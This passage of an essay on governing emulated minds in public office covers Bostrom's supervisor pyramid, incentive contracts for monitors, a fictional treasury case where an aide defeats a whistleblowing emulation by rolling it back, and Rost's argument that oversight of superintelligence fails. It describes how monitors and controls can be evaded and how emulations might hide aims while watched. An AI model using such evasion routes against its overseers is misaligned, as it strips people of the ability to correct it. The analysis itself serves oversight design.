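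It also suggests a majority vote among many similar minds to cancel out random changes in any one of them. Such a vote may be a sensible way to decide what an institution does, but a whistleblower is often the only one who disagrees. A legislature could let the majority decide on a payment while ensuring that any single dissenter can still get a message out.

### Bostrom's pyramid, and who checks the top

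In chapter 12 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an institution of emulations that check one another. Its purpose is to make emulations with good motives more intelligent without corrupting them. A few emulations receive each enhancement first, and a panel of peers without it studies the effects. If the panel is satisfied, the others receive it too. If the panel finds corruption, the affected emulations get no further enhancements and lose their part in important decisions. Because the enhanced emulations are a small minority, they should have trouble taking over.

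The panel can protect the institution only if its tests work on minds somewhat more capable than the testers. Bostrom recommends small steps and long trials, but he notes a project racing competitors might not have time for them. He also wants testing to continue indefinitely, since an emulation could hide its aims while it knew others were watching.

Bostrom imagines a pyramid of supervisors for continuous testing, with one police agent for every two workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on. With 1,000 workers there would be ten layers of supervisors, about 1,000 in all, so supervision would roughly double the cost of the work. Each supervisor can record everything its subordinates do, offer them a fake conspiracy to join, and reward, punish, pause, delete or restore them. The subordinates cannot observe the supervisor. Bostrom thinks these advantages might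 let less intelligent supervisors control more intelligent subordinates, with a few humans in charge of the whole system.

The pyramid is much better at finding disobedience than at finding abuse by those in charge. A worker cannot report what a supervisor does behind one-way glass. If complaints must also pass through all ten layers, and each layer passes on 95 percent of what it receives, only about 60 percent will reach the humans at the top. Complaints about one of the layers will be even less likely to reach them. A legislature would need a reporting channel from the workers that bypassed the supervisors, and some way to watch the humans at the top.

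People have disagreed about that last problem since antiquity. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) recounts that Plato thought it absurd for a city's guardians to need oversight, while the Roman poet Juvenal thought guards were no more trustworthy than the people they guarded. Bostrom's pyramid reflects Juvenal's view at every level except the top, where the humans in charge have to be trusted.

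An overseer can at least test whether an inspector is paying attention. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that gives a monitor an incentive to monitor, even when monitoring is costly and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. The principal sometimes secretly arranges a violation and pays the monitor for reporting it. Suppose it costs an inspector $100 to check a file, and the overseer plants an illegal payment in 5 percent of files. A bonus of $2,050 for each planted payment found makes checking slightly profitable, and a fine of $110 for each false accusation stops the inspector from flagging every file without checking.

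Grading the inspector this way only requires the overseer to remember which payments it planted, so an overseer who knows little about public finance can do it. But if the inspector finds a real crime, it will not be on the overseer's list, and an overseer who fails to recognize it would fine the inspector for an important report. Someone competent therefore has to investigate every accusation about an unplanted payment before the overseer imposes a fine.

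### An unlawful order at the treasury

An invented case illustrates how much the design of a reporting channel matters. Ines is an emulated treasury official who runs at 100 times human speed. The legislature has voted $40 million for flood defenses, but the finance minister's aide orders Ines to send the money to a company that the minister's brother owns. She recognizes that the order is unlawful and reports it.

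In the weak design, the ministry runs Ines on its own servers, saves her state every hour and keeps the only log. Reports go to an internal inspector who runs on the same servers. An administrator shows Ines's message to the aide before the inspector sees it. The aide restores her to a state saved before the order and tries again with a better story, perhaps that the legislature approved the transfer in a closed session. If each new story has a 20 percent chance of satisfying her, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 89 percent. Even if she spends half an hour of her own time on each story, ten attempts take the aide only three minutes. He deletes the earlier attempts from the log, so a later investigator finds a signed payment, a log that looks normal and an official who honestly remembers the order as lawful.

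A stronger design would take these steps:

1. Ines's report travels over a line that the ministry does not run. It reaches the audit office and a court at the same moment, and a legislative committee receives a one-line notice that an official has questioned a payment of more than $10 million.
2. The report freezes the payment for two days. It also triggers the saving of a sealed copy of Ines, which only the court and the audit office together can open.
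3. Two inspectors from unrelated templates separately read the order. They establish who gave it, what authority he cited, and who outside the ministry could confirm that authority.
4. The aide cites the closed session. A clerk looks in the legislature's own register and finds no such vote.

The clerk does not need to understand public finance to do this kind of outside check, which the SEC repeatedly failed to complete on Madoff. Ines does not need to know whether the order was a test, because she would do the same thing either way and the audit office could cancel a test before the clerk got involved.

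The aide can still roll back the working copy of Ines, but the court can consult the sealed copy, and a rollback just after a report would look suspicious. He would do better to avoid the channel, either by splitting the transfer into a hundred payments of $400,000, each too small to trigger a notice to the committee, or by looking for an official who would not object. If the minister's party controls the committee, its members may read the notice and do nothing.

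### When every check depends on one overseer

The stronger design has several checks, but they may all depend on the same few people understanding what they receive. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that oversight of a superintelligent system would fail in this way, and contrasts such a system with a central bank. The bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governors, replace them, and see whether inflation is on target. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work, because legislators and their staff economists know enough to judge the bank's performance.

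Rost argues that if the system were far more capable than its overseers in every relevant way, they could not follow its reasons, evaluate its answers or tell when it deserved a sanction, so the checks would weaken together. Its authority would be hard to call legitimate if citizens could not assess its justifications, and they would have no effective way to contest its decisions. Better institutional design might solve some of these problems, but Rost thinks legitimacy and contestation need new political theory.

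Extra checks then have the same limit as extra witnesses in the chain of four links. If three independent checks each catch half of all wrongs, but the overseer understands only 40 percent of the findings, it can act on 35 percent of wrongs. A fourth check would raise that share to 37.5 percent, while teaching the overseer to understand 60 percent of the findings would raise the share to 52.5 percent.

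Emulated officials are a milder case than the one that worries Rost, because they would think like the people they were copied from. A legislator could follow Ines's reasons if she explained them, but there would be too much work to review. A thousand officials running at 1,000 times human speed would do a million years of work in a year, and no committee could read more than a tiny fraction of it. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't access from reasoning they couldn't follow even with access, and better tools can help only with the first. Emulated officials would mostly create problems of access, at least until somebody enhanced them as Bostrom imagines.

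The legislature could hire emulations of its own to read for it, but it would then have to trust them. Rost assumes a single system but concedes that several systems with different aims might reduce some of the dangers by checking one another. Rost also suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge the results. A treasury might let emulations manage payments whose recipients can say whether the money arrived, while people keep control of secret funds.

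### Testing and deleting minds that may be persons

Many of these safeguards require someone to deceive, restart or delete a mind that may be a person. Forethought acknowledges that frequent resets and some of its tests would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, but describes them anyway, partly because unscrupulous people might use them. To show how well testers could get to know a human mind, it imagines many thousands of conversations with copies of one person, some of them drugged or under great stress, and some simulations that last for years. Testers who ran 1,000 copies for a year each and then deleted them would have used 1,000 years of human life to vet one official.

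Nobody knows whether emulations would be conscious. But an emulation accurate enough to replace an experienced official would presumably insist that it was, and the people who ran it would have a financial interest in not believing it.

Bostrom compares his own pyramid to a North Korean labor camp and proposes ways to make it more humane. The institution could use only volunteers, let them withdraw at any time, give them comfortable surroundings and enough rest, and store those it stops running, with a promise to restart them later in much better conditions. He thinks a well-funded project could take these measures if it had no close competitors.

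These protections can conflict with the reporting channel. A manager who has paused a witness could claim that she withdrew, so a witness who wants to withdraw should have to tell an outside custodian herself. Consent is also difficult because a person who agrees to let testers copy and deceive her cannot know what the copies will go through. A copy that wakes up in a frightening simulation may regret a decision it remembers making. It could use its right to withdraw, but if it believes the scene is real, it may think leaving would abandon the people it is trying to protect.

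The sealed copy of Ines reported a crime and then woke up in front of a judge, perhaps years later, with no sense that time had passed. Another Ines has her job, and the two have diverged too far to merge. If the sealed copy is a person, the court cannot simply delete her when the trial ends. It would owe her somewhere to live and the computing power to live on, so each serious report might leave the state with another person to support. A ministry that wanted fewer reports could then correctly argue that the channel was expensive.
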